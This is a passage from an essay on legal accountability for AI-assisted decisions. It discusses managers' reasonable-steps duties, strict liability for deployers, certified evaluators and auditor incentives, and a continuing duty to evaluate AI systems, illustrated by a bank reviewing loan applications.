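Under the British regime, a manager has to take reasonable steps but doesn't have to know what happened in each case. No executive could know that, because at 800 cases a day the bank decides about 200,000 applications a year. But a manager can control how many cases each reviewer gets, how often the bank tests its models, and whether anyone acts on the results. A critic could call it scapegoating to hold the manager responsible, as Champagne and Tonkens anticipated, but the manager is answerable only for steps within their control.

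This also gives the manager a reason to prevent harm. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, people make more careful choices when they expect to answer for them. However, "reasonable steps" may come to mean a thick file of policies. A regulator could guard against this by asking for the combined error rate of both models and the employee on a recent random sample.

### Strict liability for the deployer

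Strict liability would make the deployer pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI, and the organisation operating the system could not have avoided liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The person harmed would not have had to find out which model failed or who configured it, which is especially useful when several models are chained together.

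The EU did not adopt the proposal. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan or lost an Instagram account.

Critics of strict liability usually worry that it would discourage companies from using AI even where AI makes fewer mistakes. That would be harmful, and avoiding AI may also create legal risk. According to *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026), a British legal taskforce said in July that a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI.

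Whether strict liability has this effect depends on how the law treats human mistakes. Suppose staff make 100 wrong decisions a month, an AI system would make 87, and each mistake costs the victim €100. If the company is liable for every mistake, the AI system saves it €1,300 a month in compensation. If it is liable only for the AI system's mistakes, switching to the more accurate system costs it €8,700 a month. Making the company liable for wrong decisions whether a person or an AI system made them would avoid this problem.

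Liability alone also doesn't require anyone to explain what went wrong. A company could compensate everyone who complained and never investigate the cause, especially if most victims never found out that the decision was wrong. Unlike strict liability, Kiener's answerability obliges people to explain what they did and lets them avoid blame by showing that they took care. A law could require both payment and an explanation.

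### Certified evaluators

An outside evaluator could test the chain and certify that it works. Customers and courts would then not need to understand the models, and a manager would have better evidence than a supplier's promises. But *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs) points out that the companies that build AI also help to decide what counts as a good evaluation. If the industry designs the test used for certification, the test might measure what the industry's models already do well.

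The way evaluators are paid can also affect what they report. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites an experiment in India, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many of these auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the actual level. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and the factories polluted less.

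The experiment measured smoke and waste water, which is easier than judging whether a post praises an attack. Still, it is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their results, and it suggests an improvement to the DSA audits. Platforms could pay into a fund, and the European Commission could assign the auditors. The voluntary assessors now working inside AI companies could be assigned and paid in the same way.

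Even a certificate that was accurate when issued becomes outdated. The bank might have changed the model or its instructions, or halved the number of reviewers, since its process was certified.

### A duty to keep evaluating

Ho and colleagues argue that the law should require organisations to keep evaluating AI systems for as long as they use them. They open with the example of a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. A US federal agency could hardly have accepted such a clause for a high-stakes system, because government guidance requires agencies to test these systems before use and monitor them afterwards. Ho and colleagues want Congress to make such clauses unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

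Ho and colleagues don't think this needs an entirely new body of law. American statutes already require agencies to set performance goals, plan evaluations of their programmes and test what they buy. They would apply these duties to AI according to the stakes, with published performance measures for every system, continuous quality checks for riskier ones, and randomised trials for the most important.

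One such trial shows why ordinary feedback isn't enough. Ho's group worked with state and federal labour officials to test a generative AI tool that helped staff in Colorado establish the facts of unemployment claims. Staff liked the tool, and the results looked better than past performance. But it saved no time compared with a control group. It may have made different reviewers' decisions more consistent, which a satisfaction survey would not have shown.

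In response to the complaint that evaluation slows innovation, Ho and colleagues argue that it makes suppliers compete on results, which helps good products spread. Some critics say that AI agents change too much to be evaluated, but Ho and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor the whole workflow continuously instead of testing a model once. Both replies are persuasive, although continuous monitoring will cost small organisations proportionately more.

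The objection that evaluation will become paperwork is harder to answer, and Ho and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence for it. US Customs and Border Protection reported that its system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo exceeded its targets on every performance measure, but none of the measures covered accuracy or false positives. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that affected people's rights in 2024, and its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators.

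Ho and colleagues reply that these failures come from how agencies applied the laws. They propose specific measures of error, independent access to the data, enforceable rights to test, and real consequences for suppliers that refuse. The proposals are sensible, but an agency that avoided measuring false positives under the old rules will need an outside body to make it do so under new ones. The agency will also need staff, and a federal unit that had completed more than 120 evaluations since 2015 no longer exists.

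To evaluate its process, the bank could pick 20 of the 800 daily applications at random and have a second employee decide them without seeing the models' results. At five minutes each, this would take only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Over 250 working days it would produce 5,000 human labels, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 0.6 percentage points if the labels were right. A senior manager could then sign a statement of how often the whole process goes wrong, which one person can realistically understand and defend, and the bank could stop asking an employee to vouch for 800 decisions a day.
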